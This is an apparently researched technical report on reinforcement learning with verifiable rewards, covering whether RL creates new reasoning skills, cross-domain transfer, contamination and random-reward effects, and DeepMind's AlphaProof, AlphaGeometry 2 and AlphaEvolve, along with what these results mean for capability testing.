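Training a model on separate skills often does not teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by RL on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but nearly always failed problems that needed both. Sun and colleagues got a better result when they trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained it on six separate complications, such as gravity or a moving container, and it then wrote correct programs for 60 to 70% of problems that combined certain pairs of them, up from almost none. They argue that the results differ because a programmer can join two pieces of simulation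 code, whereas a mathematics problem that needs two skills may require a new idea about how they fit together. In both studies, models made little progress on problems that required a qualitatively different approach. In the bouncing-ball study, these problems used special starting positions that make the motion repeat exactly, and the trained model's score on them stayed near zero.

### What pretraining has to supply

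In a post about their work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic pass@k result holds only for tasks that the base model already does well. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested that idea in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by controlling all of the models' training data. They pretrained small models, with 100 million weights, on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every step of the working was right, to exclude lucky guesses.

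On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised single-attempt accuracy but never improved pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' finding. However, RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, improved pass@128 both on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42%. These gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or far too hard. This pattern can reconcile most of the tests in the dispute. Popular mathematics benchmarks resemble pretraining data, so RL can add little at large k, while it can add a great deal on invented puzzles.

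Zhang and colleagues also changed the setting of the arithmetic problems, for example from a school to a zoo. When the new setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not transfer the model's skill to it. When it made up 1%, all in two-operation problems, RL produced models that could solve 20-operation problems in that setting. Mid-training, a stage of training on harder material between pretraining and RL, helped further. With the same amount of compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

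Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested whether a model could learn a missing method through RL. Their task was arithmetic in a small number system with scrambled symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers taught one version of a model with 1.5 billion weights to reason forwards from the start, another to reason backwards from the result, and a third to use either direction at random. All three scored about 80% before RL. The researchers then used RL to train each version on longer problems for 500 to 1,000 training steps. The version taught both methods learned which one suited which problem and reached at least 95%. The forwards-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only version at about 50%, because neither learned the other method.

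These results conflict less than the titles suggest. RL can extend a method to longer problems, combine methods, and choose among them, but in these experiments it rarely created a method from scratch. The factory puzzles are the hardest result to explain this way, because a model that started with no successes learned a working strategy. That strategy may still have developed from fragments that already earned partial credit, though.

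### Random rewards, memorised tests and unequal budgets

Some gains from RLVR depend little on whether the rewards are correct. In June 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

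One explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule amplifies tendencies the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. Another is contamination, where the model has seen the test problems in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on freshly generated calculations that no model could have memorised. Qwen improved steadily only with correct rewards, and it then passed the best score it had reached in 16 attempts before training. Llama did not pass its own best score from before training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found no clear benefit from random rewards on a test without leaked problems.

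Memorisation is probably only part of the explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2, Qwen and Llama models with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, and the outcome depended strongly on whether the string came with a mathematics instruction. Random rewards may bring out a skill that the model has but seldom uses. If so, they should serve as a control, and any claim that training added a new ability should require better results than random rewards produce.

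Contamination can also make RL appear to add less than it does. If a base model has memorised a problem, its score at large k is inflated and RL has nothing left to add. This may have affected Yue and colleagues' result on MATH-500, where their base model scored 96.2% at k = 256. Contamination is less likely to explain their general finding, because they saw the same pattern with Llama and in programming.

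Tu and colleagues also point out that a trained model scored on many attempts will look better than a base model scored on one, regardless of what training did. They retested published models with the same verifier and averaged 32 single attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, a small model called Open-RS3 fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, while DAPO's model rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. ProRL's model fell from 48.1% to 45.6% on the same test, lost 8.7 points on Minerva and gained 6.4 on another competition set. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so changing the random seed or sampling settings can move a score by 3 to 5 points.

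A model can also score higher by attempting more questions. On a test of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 only 81. R1 was more accurate even on the questions both attempted, at 34.6% against 27.5%, so the improvement was partly real. Tu and colleagues accept that RLVR works in checkable domains, but would treat claims of better reasoning as provisional until someone has matched the budgets and checked for contamination.

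### From small open models to frontier training

These experiments are much smaller than industrial training runs. Yue and colleagues' 450 steps amounted to about 460,000 attempts, while DeepSeek's run for R1 used about 5.3 million and Xiaomi's 2026 training gets through 460,000 in 19 steps. Xiaomi's attempts are also far longer, averaging more than 12 times the 8,192-token cap Yue and colleagues set during training. Yue and colleagues' models answered in a single turn, and the researchers suggest that longer interaction with an environment might get past the limit they found. Developers now train agents this way. They also combine RL with supervised training on solutions from stronger models, and Yue and colleagues found that this kind of supervised training does add abilities. Their result therefore doesn't establish a limit on post-training as a whole.

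The conditions for learning should carry over to larger models better than the numbers, because they follow from how the training works. A large model still learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and it still needs some starting point from pretraining. But the 1% of pretraining data that Zhang and colleagues' models needed is a result for models with 100 million weights doing simple arithmetic. A frontier model is trained on far more data, so RL can probably reach more skills, and outsiders will have trouble proving that any of them was absent beforehand. *Composition-RL* offers some direct evidence on scale, since practice in combining problems helped both its smallest model and its largest, though the largest had only 30 billion weights.

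### Whether the new skills rested on old ones

None of these experiments shows an order reversal, and most could not have shown one. In Yuan and colleagues' task, the intended way to work out g(f(x)) uses both functions, and the model had learned both before RL began. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, RL could teach models the harder problems in a setting only if they had seen the simplest ones there before RL, even though the RL data also included simple problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improved the individual skills, whereas practice on individual skills helped less with combinations. That effect would tend to keep the individual skills from falling behind the combined ones.

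In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) followed models learning Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models mastered shallow, balanced expressions such as (8 − 2) × (5 + 4) before deep, lopsided ones such as 8 − (2 × (5 + 4)). Both examples use four numbers and three operations, so a tester who measured difficulty by counting operations would have expected the models to master them at the same time.

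For a model to gain a skill before its usual precursor, it needs a method that doesn't depend on the precursor. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment suggests that RL is poor at producing such a method from scratch but quickly reinforces one the model already has. A frontier model trained on a large share of public text and able to write programs probably has several methods for most tasks, including some that no human expert would use. Skills can therefore arrive out of order even if RL only strengthens existing abilities.

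Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment comes closest to testing whether a model can learn a hard task before easier ones. They used partial credit to train the model on the target puzzles without training it on easier ones first. Measuring its performance on the easier families at every stage of that run would show whether it learned them along the way or skipped them. Sampling the hard task would have given no warning, since the model failed all 12,800 attempts before it learned to solve nearly every puzzle.

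## Experiments on how training in one domain affects others

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so training it on mathematics can also change how well it programs, solves puzzles or holds a conversation. If related skills usually improve along with the trained one, a model will seldom gain a hard skill while the easier skills related to it still look weak. If related skills stay flat or get worse, a developer can greatly improve one skill while testers who track the related ones see nothing unusual.

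### The transfer table

To measure transfer, researchers make several copies of one model and train each copy on a different domain, keeping the method and the amount of data the same. They then test every copy on every domain and put the results in a table with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The table shows how each kind of training affects all the skills and which kinds improve a particular skill.

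Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used this design on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. They used GRPO to train four copies, one each on mathematics, science, logic and mixed puzzles, with 5,000 problems per copy. The logic problems were all "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some islanders always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The copy trained on these improved its score on new ones from 21% to 98%. Its mathematics score rose by 24 points, almost as much as that of the copy trained on mathematics. It gained only 3 points on the mixed puzzles, although they look more similar to the logic problems than mathematics does.

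Two other studies used some of the same tests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two older Alibaba models with 7 billion weights each, a base model and an "instruct" model that had already been post-trained. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, returned to Qwen3-4B-Base. They compared mathematics training, in which a verifier scored the answers, with training on ordinary chat requests, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scored them.

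The table gives changes in percentage points from before training to after. The mathematics score is from MATH-500, and the science score is from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The programming score is the average of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short exercises. The conversation score is from Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests with GPT-4's answers. A dash means there is no result for that test.

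| Study and starting model | Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Knights and knaves | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | +26 | +9 | – | +9 | – |
| | Science | +21 | +27 | – | +4 | – |
| | Knights and knaves | +24 | +13 | – | +77 | – |
| | Mixed puzzles | +18 | +19 | – | +13 | – |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Mathematics | +20 | – | −7 | +9 | – |
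| | Programming | −6 | – | +6 | −4 | – |
| | Knights and knaves | +12 | – | −11 | +76 | – |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | +4 | – | −7 | +15 | – |
| | Programming | +3 | – | +3 | +7 | – |
| | Knights and knaves | +4 | – | −4 | +89 | – |
| Yin and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics, with a verifier | +8 | 0 | +21 | – | +38 |
| | Chat, with a reward model | +8 | +6 | +18 | – | +53 |

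Scores rose in 20 of the 27 cells where the training and test domains differ, fell in six and stayed the same in one, though changes of 3 or 4 points may be noise. Mathematics scores improved after almost any training. Knights and knaves scores improved greatly after training on those puzzles and modestly after most other training. The studies disagree about programming: mathematics training lowered programming scores in both of Li and colleagues' models but raised them by 21 points in Yin and colleagues' model.

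Two wider surveys found similar patterns. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used problems freshly generated by a program, so the model could not have memorised the test questions. They started from an instruct model with 3 billion weights and reported results for 16 pairings of different training and test domains. Scores rose in 13 of them. Training on games raised the algebra score from 24% to 46%, and training on algorithmic tasks raised it to 53%. But when they trained on some games and tested on a game they had held back, the score rose only from 0% to 3%. The names people give to domains are therefore a poor guide to which skills will improve together.

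In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained base models with 7 and 32 billion weights, using 3,000 problems from each of six domains. The models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other domains. For logic, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting a program's output without running it), they needed training in the domain itself to improve much. Even in mathematics and programming, training on other domains mostly improved scores on the easier tests, while scores on AIME and contest programming changed considerably less.

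### Exposure in pretraining

Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the asymmetry. Base models are pretrained on vast amounts of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning can bring out those skills. The pretraining data probably contains far fewer logic puzzles, so for those the model has to learn something new from examples. Yang and colleagues offer the same explanation for their results.

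Neither team controlled its models' pretraining data, so for them this remains a hypothesis. It fits Zhang and colleagues' results with controlled pretraining, where skill carried over only to settings that pretraining had covered to some extent. It also fits the 21-point rise on MATH-500 that random rewards produced in a Qwen model. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised mathematics scores by a similar amount, 24 points, though the two experiments used different models. Some of the apparent transfer from logic to mathematics may therefore be an effect that almost any training would produce. Testing a copy of the model trained with random rewards would show how much.

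Researchers also disagree about whether mathematics is a good domain to transfer from. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed minimum accuracies for models trained in four domains. Training on mathematics helped in every other domain, and most on general reasoning questions. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks mathematics among the least useful of six domains. In its tests, training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for training on mathematics. The choice of test domains probably explains much of this disagreement. General reasoning questions often resemble word problems, whereas tracing a program or reading a table takes careful bookkeeping that competition mathematics seldom requires.

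### Answer format and the starting model

Some of the largest gains in these tables come from models learning to present their answers properly. *When Domains Interact* reports starting scores of about 10% on GPQA, where random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the untrained model must often have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. After mathematics training it scored 20%, still below guessing. On MATH-500 the copies began at around 40%, but Yin and colleagues measured 72% for the same base model with different prompts and settings. All four trained copies in *When Domains Interact* finished below 72%, so much of their 18-to-26-point gain was probably the recovery of a skill the model already had.

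Yin and colleagues' smaller gain of 8 points is better evidence of real transfer to mathematics, because they examined the errors. Before training, only 1.8% of the answers on MATH-500 had correct reasoning but a badly formatted result. After training on chat, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. They did not examine the errors in programming, where format may matter more. A larger base model from the same family scored lower than the small one on HumanEval before mathematics training (33% against 59%) but higher afterwards (87% against 83%). This reversal is hard to explain unless the untrained models often wrote code in a form that the tests could not run.

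Prompt format can also lower scores. After Li and colleagues trained their base model on mathematics, its HumanEval score rose from 70% to 82%, but its MBPP score fell from 65% to 39%. Both tests involve writing short Python programs, so a general loss of programming ability cannot explain the difference. When they trained the base model on knights and knaves instead, it scored 52% on MBPP with the prompt layout used in training and 64%, close to its original 65%, with Alibaba's standard layout. The instruct model was even more sensitive to layout after the same training, scoring 73% on MATH-500 with the training layout and 2% with the standard one.

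Earlier post-training partly protects a model's performance in other domains. Training on the number game Countdown cut the base model's HumanEval score from 70% to 24%, but lowered the instruct model's by only 3 points. A model that has already learned to answer many kinds of request is less prone to carry the habits of one task into others.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with the versions from which their developers had started, and found little transfer between domains. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9% in the trained domains and fell by 3.2% elsewhere. One reason may be that nearly all the starting versions could already follow instructions or reason at length, which left less hidden skill for training to bring out. The team then trained its own copies of a small model that DeepSeek had already taught to reason. Training on mathematics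 improved programming, and vice versa, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. Training on those less structured subjects did improve mathematics and programming.

### The reward and the neighbouring skills

Yin and colleagues found the same kind of one-way transfer between checkable tasks and conversation. Their design shows where the transfer comes from because it varies the training questions and the type of reward separately, whereas most comparisons change both together. On mathematics problems, replacing the verifier with the reward model made little difference to any skill. Training on chat requests with the reward model produced mathematics and programming scores close to those from mathematics training, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. They suggest this may be because a good reward model already gives higher scores to sound reasoning.

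In the other direction, training on mathematics improved chat, but the gains soon levelled off. The model won 64% of its Arena-Hard comparisons after mathematics training, against 79% after chat training. General-Reasoner, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects and all with checkable answers, reached only 65%. The gap between mathematics and chat training was at least as wide in a model with 8 billion weights, and it remained with a different judge model. A developer who relies on verifiers alone should therefore expect conversation to improve and then lag, though a judge model's comparisons of chat answers are weak evidence about judgment at work.

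Even a small change to the scoring rule can determine what happens to a neighbouring skill. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements, each made by removing one condition from a true undergraduate theorem. For example, a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is always bounded, but the claim fails without "closed", because 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0. The model had to supply a counterexample such as 1/x, and a program checked it.

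After supervised fine-tuning and then RL, success on new statements rose from 30% to between 46% and 49%, depending on the reward. Training on this narrow and unusual task also modestly improved the model's ordinary mathematics. Its MATH-500 score rose from 13% to 65%, but fine-tuning alone had brought it to 55%, largely by teaching the model where to put its answer. School word problems are a cleaner measure because the model already formatted those answers correctly. Its score on them was 83% at the start, 82% after fine-tuning and 88% after RL.

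Zouak and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise true theorems, which never appeared in training. With the prompt used in training, fine-tuning cut this score from 27% to zero because the model produced a "counterexample" to everything. RL that rewarded only successful refutations raised the score to 66%. RL with partial credit raised it to 33%, although both models were about equally good at refuting false statements. Partial credit rewarded the model for objects that met a theorem's remaining conditions without refuting anything, so trying was always worthwhile. Under the simpler reward, a wrong attempt earned no more than declining, and declining remained an option for the model.

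A tester might expect a model to recognise true theorems before it can refute false ones. With a pass threshold of 40% for each skill, the partial-credit model would show the reverse order, because it scored 49% on refutation and 33% on recognition. But the same model scored 71% when the researchers asked it directly whether each theorem was true. The model had the supposed precursor skill, but a badly chosen prompt hid it, so the apparent reversal would have been a failure of elicitation.

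### Reinforcement learning compared with written solutions

Training on another model's written solutions damages skills in other domains more than RL does, at least in the clearest comparison so far. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by RL from correct final answers, and another by supervised fine-tuning on full solutions that a larger model had written.

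| Test | Before training | After RL | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Contest programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Detecting false statements | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The RL-trained and fine-tuned copies were almost equally good at mathematics, but fine-tuning badly damaged several other skills that RL left intact or improved. Huan and colleagues saw the same tendency in more than 20 published models. They attribute it to RL strengthening answers the model already gives, which changes little else. When they asked for a resignation email, RL had changed which tokens the model favored at 14 points in the reply, while fine-tuning had done so at 158. Many of the 158 involved words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a mathematics solution.

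The index they use to summarise transfer divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the result. One fine-tuned model received an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks although it got worse on two of the four. Nearly all of that figure came from the planning test, where its score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%.

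RL on its own therefore specialises a model with little harm to its other skills. Developers usually combine it with supervised fine-tuning, so a released model may be much better at one skill than at others as much because fine-tuning suppressed the others as because RL improved that one.

### Training order and mixtures

A model can also get worse at a skill after learning it. *When Domains Interact* reports that a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. Training in the opposite order gave 78% in mathematics and 25% in science. A model trained on science alone scored 38% in science, so the later mathematics training had reduced the science score to the level of guessing. A precursor can therefore cross its threshold early in training and drop below it before anyone tests the finished model.

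Mixing the domains in the same batches prevents much of this. The model trained on all three together scored 80% on mathematics, 40% on science and 95% on logic. The worst sequence, science then mathematics then logic, gave 78%, 27% and 64% on the same three domains. Cheng and colleagues found that a uniform mixture of six domains usually matched or beat training on the target domain alone. Mixtures protect the skills they contain better than the ones they leave out. When Li and colleagues combined mathematics with puzzles, average programming accuracy dropped from 67% to 45%, and adding programming problems to the mixture prevented the drop.

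### How far one skill can pull ahead

Targeted RL tends to improve other skills too, though usually much less than the trained skill. It is uncommon for another skill to gain nothing, and this is most likely when pretraining covered that skill thinly. This spillover helps testers when the precursors are ordinary mathematics, programming or science, because those skills improve after many kinds of training. It also makes them less specific as warnings, since testers can infer little from a rise in mathematics about which harder skill a developer has been training.

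Training on one kind of puzzle can lower a model's score on a closely related kind. After Li and colleagues trained an instruct model on knights and knaves puzzles, its score on them rose from 10% to 99%, but its score on Zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to match people, houses and possessions from a list of clues, fell from 32% to 18%. Both tests measure deduction from a few written statements, so a tester could easily have used one as a proxy for the other.

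The difficulty of the training problems may also matter. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics of all levels and another mainly on hard problems. The second scored higher on AIME (22% against 16%) but lower on HumanEval (73% against 82%). Its HumanEval accuracy had collapsed partway through training, so the lower score may reflect one unstable run. If the effect is general, training on hard problems is the most likely to get a model past a hard threshold but helps least with easy skills in other domains.

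None of these studies chose its test domains to include both a hard skill and the specific components it needs, so they cannot show whether a model could improve at the skill without improving at its components. They measure whether performance in different domains changes together, which is a looser relationship than the one between a skill and its components.

### Larger models and longer tasks

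Most of these models had between 1.5 and 32 billion weights and answered in a single turn. Yin and colleagues note that they did not test long agentic tasks. If the pretraining explanation is right, fewer of a frontier model's skills should need dedicated training to improve. Agentic training could work against this, because an agent learns habits specific to its environment as well as ways to reason.

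Evidence from multi-turn tasks is limited and mixed. *Gym-V* (2026), a study of models that act on images, found that broad training helped across several kinds of single-turn puzzle. In four multi-turn games, training on one game mainly improved performance in that game, and sometimes made the model worse at another. The study's largest losses came when a model learned a default strategy that suited one task but was wrong for the next.

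In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training a small model in one simulated marketplace raised its score in a similar one from 0.17 to 0.49. But training it to schedule meetings lowered its scores in haggling and job interviews. For agents, transfer may depend less on a task's subject than on whether the two environments reward the same moves.

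## Specialised systems that passed experts in one domain

The transfer experiments gave a general language model extra practice in one domain. A developer can also build a system around a single verifier, so that it learns only one skill. The best-known early example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that the AI company DeepMind described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its only reward. According to the ratings in *Learning to Play* (2026), it became stronger than the other leading programs in all three. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it beat, examined 70 million, so raw speed doesn't explain its strength.

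AlphaZero had no language and could not explain its moves, so a system can surpass the best human players without their skills outside the game. Within each game, AlphaZero may still have learned skills in the usual order, since a player who keeps giving away the queen gets little practice at subtle endgames.

### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, lets a developer treat mathematics as a game of this kind. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it can serve as a verifier. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines AlphaZero's learning method with a language model.

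To train AlphaProof, DeepMind first needed problems in Lean, but people have written few. It fine-tuned its Gemini language model to translate about a million ordinary problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the resulting training set at 80 million problems. Some translations changed a problem's meaning, but this hardly mattered because AlphaProof could still practise on them, as Lemmata's detailed blog analysis, *alphaproof and the imo*, points out.

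A separate network, the prover, then searched for proofs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the search as a game. The position consists of the facts proved so far and the current goal, a move is a tactic (a command that carries out one step of a proof), and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is even, one tactic might replace the numbers with 2m and 2n, and the next might rewrite 2m + 2n as 2(m + n). After each tactic, Lean either reports an error or returns what remains to be proved.

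*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that the DeepMind team used to train its prover, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The team pretrained it on 300 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on 300,000 proof steps from Lean's main library. During reinforcement learning, half of the attempts aimed to disprove the statement instead of proving it. The first search on a statement ran 250 simulations, and each failure made the next search 17% longer, up to a cap of 16,000 simulations, reached after 27 failures. Training also gave statements in an "interesting" category a thousand times the weight of those the prover had fully proved. These settings work against the usual bias of RLVR software towards easier problems.

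Every verified proof made the prover more likely to choose similar steps, which helped it with harder problems. AlphaProof kept training during the contest, generating variations of a problem it could not solve and practising on them until it found a full solution to the original. Prakash and Buvanesh's small model, which at first failed every attempt, began to succeed in much the same way.

### AlphaGeometry 2

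DeepMind built a different system, AlphaGeometry 2, for geometry. A language model suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic engine uses fixed rules to work out everything that follows. The language model learned from computer-generated examples, without reinforcement learning. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the system solved 84% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, better than the average gold medallist and up from 54% for the first AlphaGeometry.

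A computer may need little skill at choosing what to add to the diagram, which people regard as the creative part of an Olympiad geometry problem. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) tested a system that added points at random and used fast deduction for the rest. It solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad problems, about as many as the first AlphaGeometry. Replacing the random choices with simple rules of thumb raised the total to 28.

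### The order of success at the 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 on that year's problems, which people had translated by hand into formal language. The systems solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds but took up to three days on others. They scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

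*Report on the 65th Annual International Mathematical Olympiad* (Bajnok, Berman and Treviño, 2025) gives the contestants' results. Two of the problems were in combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging separate objects.

| Problem | Subject | Contestants with full marks, of 609 | DeepMind's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 413 | Solved |
| 2 | Number theory | 156 | Solved |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 8 | Not solved |
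| 4 | Geometry | 393 | Solved |
| 5 | Combinatorics | 154 | Not solved |
| 6 | Algebra | 5 | Solved |

The clearest reversal is between problems 5 and 6. At least 149 contestants solved problem 5 but not problem 6, while AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 5. Problem 3 adds little evidence, since only three more contestants solved it than solved problem 6.

The organisers set the problems before anyone attempted them, so nobody could have produced this reversal by adjusting the thresholds afterwards. However, the reversal comes from one selected pair of problems. There are eight ways to pair a problem that the systems solved with one they did not, and in six of them more contestants had solved the one that the systems solved, though the margin between problems 2 and 5 was two people. The systems mostly followed the order of difficulty for humans, with one large exception.

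Contestants' scores also overstate how much harder problem 6 is. Lemmata notes that students expect the last problem of each day to be the hardest, so many of the 482 zeros on problem 6 may be blank pages from students who spent their time on other problems. AlphaProof had days to work, so it didn't have to choose between problems.

Two problems are too few to establish a weakness in a whole subject, but Hubert and colleagues report AlphaProof's results on a larger set of Olympiad problems. They measure computation by the time it would take on one TPU, Google's AI chip. With two TPU-minutes per problem, AlphaProof solved 44.8% of the algebra problems, 38.6% of those in number theory and 11.2% of those in combinatorics. With 500 TPU-days per problem and extra training on variations, it solved 72.6% in algebra, 75.7% in number theory and 20.3% in combinatorics. Even with 360,000 times as much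 computation per problem, AlphaProof solved a smaller share of the combinatorics problems than it had solved in algebra with two TPU-minutes.

### Why combinatorics lagged

Some people had expected combinatorics to suit computers, which can count cases and simulate games quickly, and one of them said so on a Lean forum on the day of the announcement. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, replied that simulations can suggest a strategy, but they prove it works only if they cover everything an opponent could do. Another participant added that people also find combinatorics problems and their solutions hard to write in Lean.

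In Problem 5, for example, a snail has to cross a grid that contains hidden monsters, and returns to the start whenever it meets one. The question is how many attempts it needs to be sure of getting across. The answer is three, and a person can explain why with a few sketches. To state the problem in Lean, someone has to define a strategy as a function that takes everything the snail has learned so far and returns its next path. According to Lemmata, DeepMind's team apparently needed more than a day to do this.

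The system may also have failed before it reached the proof. On problems that ask for a number, Gemini proposed on the order of 100 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. When Lemmata asked o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, for 300 likely answers to problem 5, the correct answer, 3, was not among them. If Gemini missed it too, AlphaProof never tried to prove the right statement.

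Whichever explanation is right, mathematics problems that people find equally hard can differ in how easily they can be formalised for a verifier. Contestants found Problems 2 and 5 equally hard, but only one was easy to put into Lean. A forecast based on human difficulty would have missed that difference.

### A proof without the usual intermediate steps

The snail puzzle is not a component of problem 6, so the reversal concerns only what people find easier. AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 offers some evidence about components. The problem is to find how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take when f is a function on the rational numbers that satisfies at least one of two equations for every pair of inputs. The answer is at most two. The solution that Bajnok and colleagues give begins by proving general facts about such functions, for example that they never give the same output for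 two different inputs. The rest of the argument depends on these facts.

As far as Lemmata could tell, AlphaProof's proof establishes nothing general about the function. It applies the equations repeatedly and works through a great many cases. A tester who had chosen "proves general properties of a function" as the precursor for this kind of problem would have been watching for a step that the proof did not use. AlphaProof might have managed that step if asked, so the proof is evidence of a different route, not of a missing skill. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who marked the solutions, had a higher opinion of them than Lemmata and praised a "non-obvious construction".

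AlphaProof also did not learn to write clear proofs. The mathematician Floris van Doorn noticed that its solution to problem 2 opens with a pointless induction on the number 12 and carries out the actual argument inside it. Lean accepts such steps, so training did not push AlphaProof to drop them. In the discussion with Wieser, Kim Morrison thought the strange style suggested that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from human proofs.

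### AlphaEvolve: search without retraining

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also depends on a verifier, but it keeps its language models' weights fixed and uses the models to search for better programs.

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. For assigning jobs to computers in a data centre, the evaluator might replay a day's jobs and measure how much capacity goes unused. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, which contains everything it has found out about the problem, and repeatedly uses a language model to edit some of the better ones and the evaluator to score the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only the highest-ranking correct programs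 go back into the population, and AlphaEvolve uses methods such as keeping separate groups, or islands, so that the programs do not all become alike.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses of AlphaEvolve, including scheduling work in data centres, speeding up matrix multiplication and designing hardware circuits. The 2026 work on encryption applies it to code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. The search doesn't seem to depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

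AlphaEvolve depends on people. The expert users studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

The language model in AlphaEvolve doesn't change, so it scores the same on ordinary tests before and after a discovery. A tester who had only the model, without an evaluator and thousands of attempts, would see no sign of what the whole system can do. AlphaEvolve is therefore an extreme case of elicitation and offers no evidence about the order in which training builds skills.

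### Successors in 2026

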